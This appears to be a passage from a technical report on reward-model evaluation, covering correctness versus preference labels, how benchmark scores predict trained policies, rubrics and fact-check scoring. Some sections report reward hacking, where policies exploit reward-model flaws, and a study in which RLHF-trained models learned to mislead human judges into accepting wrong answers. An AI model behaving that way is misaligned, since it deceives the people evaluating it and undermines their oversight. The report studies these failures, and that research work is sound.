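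When a developer is choosing between an old reward model and a much stronger new one, the model that does better on correctness pairs will very likely predict people's votes better too, whatever the reason for the link. Developers more often choose among models of similar strength, where a lead of two or three points on correctness pairs is only weak evidence of which model people would agree with more.

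PPE's votes don't measure only open-ended judgement either, because visitors to Chatbot Arena also ask mathematics and programming questions. This overlap with the checkable tasks should raise the correlation somewhat.

### The same reward model on different subjects

Votes sorted by subject partly avoid this overlap. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two reward models predicted the human winner in four kinds of Arena votes. The models are the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and a private model that Arena, the organisation that collects the votes, trained on more than five million preference pairs.

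| Kind of prompt | Arena's private model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Other expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests, no code or mathematics | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The models score 11 to 13 points higher on mathematics than on everyday requests, but no higher on coding, which suggests that checkable subjects aren't always easier. Coding is the public model's lowest score of the four categories. One possible reason is that a correct answer settles most mathematics questions, while people can still disagree about which of two working programs is better. The samples are small, though, with 120 pairs for mathematics and 376 for everyday requests.

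Liu and colleagues also tested the public model on correctness pairs in the same subjects, and it ranked 82.1% of JudgeBench's mathematics pairs and 73.8% of its coding pairs correctly. On pairs labelled by votes, it got 70.8% and 57.3%. These gaps are rough estimates because the prompts differ and JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs. But accuracy seems to fall when the label changes from correctness to preference, even if the subject stays the same.

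More surprisingly, this model agreed with only 59.6% of the votes on everyday requests here, although it had agreed with 70.6% of PPE's votes, which come from the same website. PPE's votes date from 2024 and compare older models. So b isn't fixed, and an evaluator who measured it on PPE in 2024 could overestimate it by more than ten points on newer responses.

An error of this size changes how language models rank. When Li and colleagues used each of the two reward models to rank 18 language models by their responses to everyday requests, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.25. A similar comparison on open-ended mathematics prompts gave 0.62. The choice of reward model therefore matters most on requests where correctness pairs can't guide it.

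### Does being correct make a chatbot popular?

There is also less direct evidence from the language models that write responses, rather than the reward models that judge them. If the chatbots that get the most answers right were also the ones people like best, judging correctness would be a good substitute for judging what people like.

Li and colleagues compared the 18 language models' rankings on benchmarks with known answers to their rankings on open-ended prompts in the same subject, as scored by Arena's private model. The rank correlations were 0.77 for coding, 0.70 for other expert knowledge and 0.57 for mathematics. Public Arena rankings, which use votes instead of a reward model, gave similar figures (0.76, 0.70 and 0.68). So chatbots that are more often correct tend to be more popular, but there are many exceptions. GPT-5.5, for example, was fourth on Arena's mathematics list and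 29th on its coding list.

An older paper, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), reports a weaker link. It compared the scores of eight leading language models on two benchmarks with known answers, HELM and LiveBench, and on two measures of preference, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard, the latter of which uses a language model as the judge. HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other, and the two preference measures at 0.81. Correlations between the benchmarks with known answers and the preference measures ranged from 0.40 to 0.68.

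The abstract says that the preferences of language-model judges "do not correlate with concrete measures" of safety, knowledge and instruction-following. These correlations of 0.40 to 0.68 don't support a claim that strong. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 before we can be confident that it isn't zero, so the figures are compatible with either no link or a fairly strong one.

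Feuer and colleagues' experiments on the judges are more useful, because they suggest how accuracy on checkable pairs could fail to carry over to open-ended tasks. The researchers took one chatbot's responses to the Arena-Hard prompts, changed them all in one respect, and measured how much the chatbot's score fell.

| Change to every response | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
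| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had explicit instructions to consider correctness, but it penalised a rude, sarcastic tone about seven times as heavily as a factual error. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the sarcasm affects every sentence and the error only one, and most people would dislike a chatbot that is rude to them. But the judge also penalised shortening the responses almost five times as heavily as making them wrong, which is harder to defend.

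The judge may have missed many of the errors. If it noticed them, it gave correctness little weight, and a test on correctness pairs can easily fail to detect that.

### What happens when training favours correctness

Correlations between existing reward models can't show what happens when someone trains a model to improve one kind of judgement. A developer who trains on correctness pairs because they are cheap to label wants to know whether the model will also get better at judging responses to open-ended requests. The cleanest experiment would train one copy of a language model on correctness pairs and another on the same number of preference pairs, then test both on open-ended requests. The available training results come from less controlled comparisons.

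J1 is a family of generative reward models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they judge. Liu and colleagues list J1's published scores on PPE beside those of other models.

| Reward model or judge | PPE, correctness | PPE, votes |
|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| J1-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 60.3% |

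J1-Llama-70B beats GPT-4o by almost six points on correctness but trails it by more than one point on agreement with human votes. DeepSeek-GRM-27B is 12.5 points behind J1-Llama-70B on correctness but only one point behind on votes. Reasoning before the verdict could well explain this pattern, since working through a problem helps a judge find the right answer more than it helps predict what a Chatbot Arena visitor will like. Human votes are also noisy, which shrinks the differences in the last column.

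Taking the majority of 32 J1 verdicts on each pair slightly raised both correctness and agreement with votes. The small version gained 2.7 points in correctness and 0.3 in agreement, while the large version gained 0.8 and 0.7.

The RM-R1 family comes closer to an experiment, because its developers trained generative reward models from different starting points. Some began as ordinary Qwen chat models. Others, judging by their names, began as Qwen models that had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, whose own training rewarded correct answers.

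| RM-R1 model | Benchmark | Ordinary start | Reasoning start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | RM-Bench | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| 32 billion parameters | RMB | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | Writing, English | 81.8% | 56.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | Writing, Chinese | 73.3% | 50.3% |

Starting from a reasoning model raised accuracy by almost five points on RM-Bench, where more than half of the prompts are mathematics or code. It lowered accuracy by about three points on RMB's everyday requests and by more than 20 on Ying and colleagues' writing pairs. We would expect this pattern if heavy training on checkable problems made a model better at judging correctness and worse at judging prose. The evidence is only suggestive, because the starting models may differ in other ways, and the 7B models in both comparisons have no published scores on correctness pairs.

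Skywork-Reward-V2, by contrast, shows that a reward model can agree with votes much more often than earlier models even when most of its training data is objective. Liu and colleagues labelled part of their data in detail, and estimate from it that about 75% of the preference pairs are objective. Coding and mathematics make up 40% of the data, and creative writing only 4%. The best model trained on this mixture agreed with 79.8% of PPE's votes, while none of the 24 older scalar models had exceeded 64.2%.

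But a quarter of 26 million is more than six million subjective pairs, far more than most reward models are trained on, and these may explain much of the result. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding from *WorldPM* (2025) that reward models improved predictably with scale on objective preferences but not on subjective ones. If that holds generally, adding more correctness pairs will keep raising accuracy on checkable pairs long after accuracy on open-ended tasks has stopped improving.

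The best evidence of real transfer still comes from Themis, where training reward models only on correctness pairs also made them better at judging other qualities of code. But judging a poem or a condolence message differs much more from judging correctness than judging the readability of code does.

None of this gives a formula for turning a into b, so a developer who wants to know b has to measure it. About 400 preference pairs from a chatbot's own open-ended requests are enough to estimate b with a margin of error of five points either way. If those requests are 70% of use and the score on checkable requests is well established, the margin on overall accuracy is about 3.5 points either way; without measuring b, overall accuracy could fall anywhere in a 70-point range.

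## Whether benchmark scores predict how a trained model turns out

Measuring a reward model's accuracy on both checkable and open-ended requests shows only how it ranks responses collected in advance. Training produces new responses and favours the ones that score highest. Suppose a reward model gives very high scores to responses that quote an invented expert, and one in 500 benchmark responses does this. The fault can affect at most about 0.4% of the benchmark's pairs, so it hardly changes the accuracy. But a policy trained with this reward model could learn to quote an invented expert in every response.

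A trained policy is a stronger test of a reward model than any fixed set of response pairs, but training takes so much compute that few researchers have trained enough policies to compare the results with benchmark scores.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran this test for PPE in 2024. They made nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, and trained each with a different reward model. The original chatbot wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored them all. The highest-scoring response became "chosen", and a response from a randomly drawn rank became "rejected".

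They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on such pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. The penalty for each pair is the one used to train reward models, with each response's score replaced by

s(response) = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the original model)

The penalty falls as the policy becomes more likely to write the chosen response and less likely to write the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the policy moves from the original model.

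Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes on the policies' responses in six days. The table shows each policy's Arena score and its reward model's accuracy in percent.

| Reward model used for training | Policy's Arena score | Correctness, mean of five domains | MATH | Agreement with PPE's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69 | 79 | 67 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62 | 71 | 65 |
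| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 60 | 73 | 62 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 64 | 68 | 59 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61 | 71 | 61 |
| None (original chatbot) | 1178 | – | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61 | 70 | 62 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56 | 63 | 57 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 63 | 70 | 61 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 61 | 65 | 59 |

The choice of reward model made a modest difference. On the usual Arena scale, a 44-point lead means the best policy would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the last four policies are indistinguishable from one another and from the original chatbot.

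Frick and colleagues found that mathematics was the most predictive of the five correctness domains. Overall, agreement with human votes predicted the Arena scores better than correctness did. When they adjusted the Arena scores for response style, the correlations weakened slightly for agreement with votes and did not change for correctness. This would make sense if the people who voted in the benchmark and those who voted on the policies preferred similar styles.

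Nine reward models are too few to settle any of this. The correlations below are this report's own calculations from the published tables, which round the correctness figures to whole percentage points.

| Accuracy measured on | Correlation with Arena score | 95% interval | Without Athene-RM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Correctness, mean of five domains | 0.60 | −0.10 to 0.90 | 0.33 |
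| MATH | 0.75 | 0.17 to 0.94 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.49 | −0.26 to 0.87 | 0.20 |
| MBPP-Plus | 0.41 | −0.35 to 0.84 | 0.24 |
| IFEval | 0.16 | −0.57 to 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | −0.57 to 0.74 | −0.30 |

The correlation of 0.60 for mean correctness is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. Leaving out the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, cuts it to 0.33. Removing an extreme case often lowers a correlation, but a solid result shouldn't depend so much on one of nine models. The intervals also overlap too much to show that votes predict better than correctness, or that mathematics predicts better than code.

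Individual reward models give mixed evidence on whether correctness scores predict policy performance. OffsetBias had the second-lowest agreement with votes of the nine, but its policy came fourth. Its correctness score, the second highest, predicted that result better. InternLM2-20B scored three points higher on correctness than its 7B relative, but the policy trained with it finished 31 points lower.

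The highest correlations in the paper warrant extra caution because Frick and colleagues compared many measures with the same nine outcomes. With nine outcomes, about one unrelated measure in 20 will have a correlation above 0.67 or below -0.67 by chance. They report a correlation of 0.80 for a measure that gives most weight to the categories where a reward model agrees least with votes. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training. That is plausible, but confirming the correlation would require testing a new set of reward models.

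The original RewardBench was a worse predictor than any of these measures of accuracy on votes. Among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a lower Arena score. Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the RewardBench scores varied little and other differences between the models could easily have mattered more.

### Predicting correctness from correctness

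Malik and colleagues compared far more reward models, 113 in all. They took 16 responses to each prompt from one chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and used each reward model to pick the best. The chosen responses' average score on seven existing benchmarks correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. With 113 models, sampling error can't explain a correlation this strong, although many of the reward models are variants that the same team trained.

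However, six of the seven outcome benchmarks have checkable answers, covering mathematics, code, mechanical constraints, short facts and reasoning puzzles. Only AlpacaEval 2 is open-ended, and a language model judges its responses. Picking a correct mathematics solution from 16 candidates is nearly the same task as picking one from four, as RewardBench 2 requires. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore partly a correlation between two similar tests. It shows that RewardBench 2 measures something stable and that its score is useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-N selection on such tasks.

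The correlation is much weaker evidence about a general chatbot, because open-ended prompts have one seventh of the weight in the outcome but make up roughly three quarters of what people ask. A useful test can also look useless if the outcome benchmarks don't measure the skills it tests. Two of RewardBench 2's domains, Focus and Ties, correlated less strongly with the outcomes, and Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven benchmarks directly tests the skills these domains measure.

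Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Unlike the training in the DPO experiment, PPO uses new responses throughout. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, again mostly ones with checkable answers. A version of it trained with DPO, on the preference data they used for their own reward models, averaged 60.3.

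Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but the benefit of a higher benchmark score soon levelled off. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, even though a gap of almost 19 points would normally decide which reward model a developer picks.

The reported result for each reward model comes from the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from partway through training) across various training settings, which may have hidden some differences. If a policy improved for a while and then collapsed because it exploited a weakness in the reward model, its best checkpoint would still look good. A developer who also saves and tests checkpoints can avoid the collapse, but one who trains for a fixed time might not.

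The model that a reward model was built from mattered more than its benchmark score. Policies did much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different models, for example when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train a Tulu policy. They also did worse when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench 2 therefore failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

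### Mistakes that matter more under training

If a reward model's mistakes were random noise, its accuracy would predict the outcome well. Suppose that each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution. Take the improvement over a random response that a perfect reward model would achieve in best-of-N selection, and call this the possible gain. A little algebra shows that

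share of the possible gain = sin(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

with accuracy written as a fraction. A reward model with 70% pairwise accuracy gets 59% of the possible gain, one with 80% gets 81%, and one with 90% gets 95%. These shares are the same for every N. Each further improvement in accuracy is worth less, so even in this simple case we should expect some levelling off among good reward models.

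Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how closely reality follows this picture. They trained ten reward models from one language model, after reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the standard of true quality, while the other nine served as imperfect copies of it. This gave 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers measured

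share of gain kept = (J(copy) − J(start)) / (J(standard) − J(start))

where J is the average score that the standard gives to a policy's responses. If the starting policy scores 1, a policy trained with the standard scores 3 and a policy trained with the copy scores 2.5, the copy keeps 75% of the gain.

The copies' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. So accuracy helped predict the result, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. For some standards, the true score started falling as selection intensified. Independent normal errors can't cause that, because a higher score would still mean higher quality on average. The reward models must have had errors that selection favored, like the invented expert.

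Wen and colleagues also compared accuracy on one kind of prompt with results on another. The table shows how well accuracy on each part of RewardBench predicted results on ordinary chat prompts.

| Accuracy measured on | Chat results, best-of-N | Chat results, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Harder chat | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Code | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Safety | 0.66 | 0.61 |

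For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics predicted chat results about as well as accuracy on chat did. For PPO, it hardly predicted results on either chat or mathematics (0.15 for mathematics), so the weak link to chat doesn't show that mathematical judgement fails to carry over. The problem may be RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which a reward model can judge correctly from the answer's format alone. PPE's mathematics pairs don't have this flaw, which could be one reason they predicted Arena scores better.

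A larger limitation is that the experiment's reward models differ mainly in how many of their training labels the researchers reversed, while real reward models also differ in size, training data and the kinds of answers they score highly. The researchers also measured quality with another reward model rather than human judgments, so the results are better evidence of how reward model errors affect training than of what users would think.

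Accuracy best predicted PPO results when the test compared a very good response with a middling one, and best-of-N results when it compared a middling response with a poor one. PPO pushes the policy further towards high scores, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks good responses. This is a problem for correctness benchmarks in particular, because they have no label for a pair of good responses that are both correct.

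### When the scores are too close together

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still train a policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025), which Malik and colleagues cite, found that training also depends on reward variance, meaning how widely the reward model's scores vary across the policy's responses to a prompt.

Suppose a policy writes one of four responses, each with a probability of 25%, and two reward models score them as follows.

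| Response | True quality | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.03 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward model ranks all six pairs correctly. The second swaps B and C, so its accuracy is 83%. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each step changes a response's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability, in proportion to

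probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

For response A, this is 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375 with the first reward model and 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 with the second. After one full step, the policy trained with the first reward model writes A 25.1% of the time, and its average true quality has risen from 1.5 to 1.503. The policy trained with the second reward model, which is less accurate, writes A 35.0% of the time, and its average true quality has risen much further, to 1.747.

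In this example, a developer could fix the problem by multiplying the first model's scores by 100, and many training programs rescale scores automatically. But real scores contain noise, which rescaling enlarges along with the useful differences. If the first model's scores changed by 0.02 whenever someone reworded a response, the noise would obscure the differences in quality.

Low variance does no harm in best-of-N selection, where both reward models would pick A from the four responses. It also matters little in PPE's DPO experiment, because Frick and colleagues used the scores only to rank responses. This may partly explain why RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-16 results so much better than PPO results. Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might give widely spread scores to one chatbot's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, which could help explain why a shared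 origin mattered in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

*SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software-engineering agents, also found that two reward models could be almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts and still give very different results in reinforcement learning. It identifies two other properties that matter for training, which are how accurately a reward model classifies individual attempts as successes or failures and how well calibrated it is. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the attempts to which it gives an 80% chance of success will succeed. A reward model could lack both properties and still rank attempts perfectly. For example, if it gave every successful attempt a 52% chance of success and every failed one 51%, its pairwise accuracy would be 100%.

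### Outcomes that aren't about correctness

Newer studies have looked at outcomes that depend less on right and wrong answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a user whose preferences are known. Both responses to each question are accurate and relevant, but one covers what the user wanted and the other avoids it. These pairs test how well a response fits the user, which is one of the qualities that correctness labels don't measure.

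Ma and colleagues then ranked six scalar reward models by accuracy on these pairs and by the quality of the resulting responses. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model steers a policy, mainly because two older sets of personalised pairs did worse, with correlations of 0.14 or less. But with six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before we can be confident that it isn't zero. The narrow margins of error they report for each reward model's accuracy support the ranking on the benchmark, but six reward models are still too few to establish correlations this small.

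The low correlations are especially discouraging because the setup favoured the benchmark. The policies answered the benchmark's own questions, and a language model graded their answers against the same lists of users' wishes that had defined the better response in each pair. The correlations would probably be even lower on new questions. However, the policies were very small (0.5 billion parameters), and larger ones might give different results.

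*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It had reward models pick the best of 16 replies from four small chatbots, then measured how closely the picks resembled a reference counsellor's reply. Reward models' ranks on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.63 with their ranks on this measure, compared with 0.70 for the paper's own counselling benchmark. The p-values imply that both correlations come from only nine reward models, so the difference is negligible.

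RewardBench 2 isn't about counselling, so the 0.63 may offer some encouragement for correctness labels, but the outcome measure limits what it shows. BERTScore estimates how similar two texts are in meaning and wording, so a good reply that takes a different approach from the reference counsellor could get a low score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. The counselling benchmark has its own circularity, because its preferred responses are also the original counsellors' replies. The study also selected replies without training a policy, so it can't show what the chatbots would learn from these reward models.

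### When approval rises but correctness doesn't

Judging trained models by human votes avoids the circularity of using correctness to test a measure of correctness, but a policy can win votes for the wrong reasons. In PPE, a baseline that used only response length matched 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than three of the nine reward models in the training experiment did. It matched only 6% of the votes in which the shorter response won. Longer responses may often be more helpful, but a policy could also gain votes by padding its answers.

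Being more convincing can raise approval too. Let c be the share of a policy's answers that are correct, and let f be the share of its wrong answers that people accept. If people accept every correct answer, then

approval = c + (1 − c)f

Suppose half the answers are correct, and people accept all of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 70%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that people accept 65% of them, approval rises to 82.5% even though the policy is no more accurate.

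In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues applied ordinary RLHF to models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge the results. The trained models won more approval but did not become more correct, and people accepted wrong answers more often than before. The researchers hadn't set out to train models that mislead people.

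They could detect this because both tasks had known answers. If they had measured only approval, as an Arena-style vote does, the training would have looked successful. This is the strongest argument for keeping checkable tasks when evaluating a trained policy, even one that will mostly handle open-ended requests.

A reward model that scores high on correctness pairs may still reward persuasive wrong answers during training. The wrong answers in a benchmark come from models that existed when it was built, and a policy in training may learn to produce more persuasive ones. A developer can look for these by running a checker on the policy's answers at several points during training. If approval rises while correctness stays flat, the developer can pair the newly accepted wrong answers with correct ones and test whether the reward model also scores the wrong ones higher.

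## Tests that go beyond right and wrong answers

Evaluators can use a checker to find out whether a policy's wrong answers are getting more persuasive, but not whether its emails or health advice are getting better. To test a reward model on requests like these, they need another source of labels. People can supply them, but they often split almost evenly on open-ended requests, so evaluators use several methods to get labels that are easier to defend than a single vote.

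### Answering a slightly different request

Suppose a user asks for a week of vegetarian dinners and mentions that they have no oven. A language model rewrites the request to say that they have no fridge instead, and a chatbot answers both versions. The two dinner plans are probably about equally long and well written, but the second may include a lasagne, which needs an oven. The evaluator can label the first plan as better without judging the recipes, because the second plan answers a request that the user didn't make.

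Malik and colleagues built the Focus part of RewardBench 2 this way, following an earlier benchmark, LLMBar. For each prompt, three of the four responses miss the original request in some way. The researchers checked by hand that the method worked, but not for every example. Some labels may therefore be unreliable, since a plan written for someone without a fridge could consist of seven stews that would also suit someone without an oven.

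A reward model's Focus score depends heavily on its training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8B language model on two datasets. The one trained on Skywork's data got 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on factuality, while the one trained on Tulu's data got 71.3% and 74.3%. Detecting off-target responses is evidently a different skill from detecting false ones. A 70B model trained on the Tulu data scored lower on Focus than the 8B one, at 63.2%.

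Focus tests relevance and doesn't compare degrees of quality. No prompt requires the reward model to choose between a dull dinner plan and an appealing one when both suit the user. Deliberate faults may also be easier to spot than accidental ones, as Malik and colleagues found with factual errors.

### Scoring a response item by item

Rubrics cover more of what people want. A rubric is a list of things that a good response to one particular prompt should do or avoid, and a person or a language model marks each item as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned the marks into a score with the formula

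score = (sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all the weights)

The rubric items fall into four categories, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. A response meets a pitfall item by avoiding the mistake it describes. Here is a small rubric with these weights for an email asking a landlord to repair the heating.

| Item | Weight | Email A | Email B |
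|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the repair | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Says how long the heating has been broken | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Offers times for a visit | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Avoids threats | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 2.0 / 2.9 = 69% | 1.9 / 2.9 = 66% |

An evaluator can now label A as better and test whether a reward model scores it higher. Each mark is easy to defend, but the ranking is harder to defend because it also depends on the weights. If the weight for avoiding threats were above 1.0 instead of 0.9, B would rank higher. Gunjal and colleagues chose their four weights by hand, and another evaluator could reasonably choose others.

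One way to avoid the problem is to keep only pairs in which the better response meets every item the other one meets, plus at least one more. The better response then scores higher under any positive weights. But this throws out pairs like A and B, which test how much weight a reward model gives a threat.

Someone must also choose the items. Gunjal and colleagues mostly had language models write them, using a reference answer as a substitute for an expert. One of their published examples asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence saying that ethanol is the better solvent, so the model had to come up with most of the seven items itself. One item, worth 4 of the 24 positive points, requires the response to explain immulcifiers. A strict grader could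 withhold those points from a response that correctly says there is no such thing.

Even so, rubrics worked fairly well for training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7B policy with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with about 48,000 rubric items written by clinicians. The policy scored 23.9% when its reward was a language model's rating of each response from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when that model was also given a reference answer. It scored 34.8% with rubrics written by clinicians and 35.9% with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers. However, HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, so it may favor policies that learned to satisfy checklists.

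In these experiments, the choice of items mattered more than the weights. A policy trained only on essential items scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric, but removing the category labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8%. The judge that gave the best results overall read the whole rubric and gave a single rating instead of using the formula, so its weights were implicit and nobody could inspect them.

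### Do rubric scores match expert judgment?

A language model usually does the marking, and its marks don't always match an expert's. HealthBench compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians using macro-F1. This measure averages the grader's F1 score on items that physicians marked "met" with its F1 score on items they marked "not met". Guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect agreement gets 1. GPT-4.1 got 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got almost the same figure, 0.707, when it repeated the test on 3,000 of the responses.

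Part of the shortfall arises because experts disagree with one another. In *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, individual experts matched the final agreed marks on 81–86% of items. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions and found substantial but uneven agreement.

Grading is more reliable on some tasks. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that AI agents act on, reports that a language model gave the same mark as psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they differed, the model most often gave full credit for an item that the psychologists considered half met. In *iRULER* (2026), a language model's essay scores agreed better with those of two writing tutors when it used a rubric (0.88, where 1 is perfect) than when it didn't (0.76). Agreement on individual criteria was lower, between 0.53 and 0.73, presumably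 because some of the errors cancel out in the total.

These figures measure whether a grader applies a given rubric correctly, and even that is harder for open-ended requests. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models did poorly on RubricEval, a benchmark of rubric-based judges, especially where there is no well-defined correct answer. Rewriting vague rubric items doesn't necessarily help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people.

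A rubric can also fail when the grader applies it perfectly, because none of its items cover the error. To test this, Farrow and colleagues had a model insert a single medical error into each of another model's answers to health questions, then scored both versions with the benchmark's rubric. Clinical reviewers looked at a sample of the errors, and in 80% of their verdicts they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the two versions most often tied. With ties counted as half, HealthBench's rubrics ranked the original higher in only 59.9% of pairs. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two items per question instead of eleven, the result was close to chance.

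Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, even though the reviewers agreed that they mattered. This is probably because a rubric writer can ask for the right drug but can't list every wrong dose. An evaluator who used rubric totals as gold labels couldn't credit a reward model for detecting a hundredfold overdose, and might even mark it wrong.

Farrow and colleagues then searched for evidence on each claim in 380 of the tied pairs. They report that this flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were actually wrong.

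### Adding fact checks to a preference score

Rubrics and checkers can also work together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a study in which training with correct-answer rewards for some questions and rubrics for others beat either one alone. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, had earlier combined checks with an ordinary reward model in a system called RewardAgent. Its score for a response is

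score = λ × preference score + sum of (weight × check result)

A language model first reads the prompt and decides which checks to run. The factuality check looks for claims on which two responses differ, gathers evidence about those claims, and scores each response from 0 to 1. Checking only the differences saves a lot of searching. The constraint check writes and runs a short program for each mechanical requirement, such as a word limit.

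The table shows how adding the checks changed the accuracy of ArmoRM, the reward model that supplied the preference score. GPT-4o mini ran the checks.

| Test | ArmoRM alone | RewardAgent |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, normal | 76.7% | 86.0% |
| RM-Bench chat, hard | 34.6% | 60.2% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 51.9% | 68.2% |
| Constraints, only one broken | 59.5% | 78.0% |
| Overall | 56.5% | 72.5% |

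The extra language model doesn't explain the gain by itself. When Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score the responses directly instead of running the checks, average accuracy was only about 58%. Using a search engine to find evidence gave slightly lower accuracy (70.3%) than relying on the model's internal knowledge, which they suggest was because the search results contained irrelevant material.

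Every test in the table has right and wrong answers, so the gains don't show that RewardAgent is better at judging an email. The training results are more informative. Peng and colleagues used a version built on small open models to choose training pairs from a 7B policy's own responses. The policy trained on these pairs scored 55.3% on factual questions, compared with 51.6% when trained on ArmoRM's choices, and 58.2% on mechanical instructions, compared with 52.7%. On MT-Bench, which tests open-ended conversation, it scored 6.1 out of 10, compared with 6.0. When the responses came from an existing dataset, training on RewardAgent's choices gave a lower MT-Bench score than training on ArmoRM's, 5.8 compared with 6.0.

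RewardAgent also needs weights, and Peng and colleagues set them all to 1.0. Equal weights don't ensure equal influence, because a reward model's scores have no fixed scale. If the preference scores of two responses usually differ by 0.1 and a check result can differ by a whole point, the check will nearly always decide which response scores higher. Multiplying the preference scores by 20 would reverse this without changing how the reward model ranks responses. For a test, reporting the preference and check results separately is safer, because readers can then choose their own weights.

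### Keeping the pairs that experts agree on

Some judgments don't split into items or checks. For example, a research proposal can be clear, feasible and relevant but still not worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build a test of this kind of judgment for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the labels.

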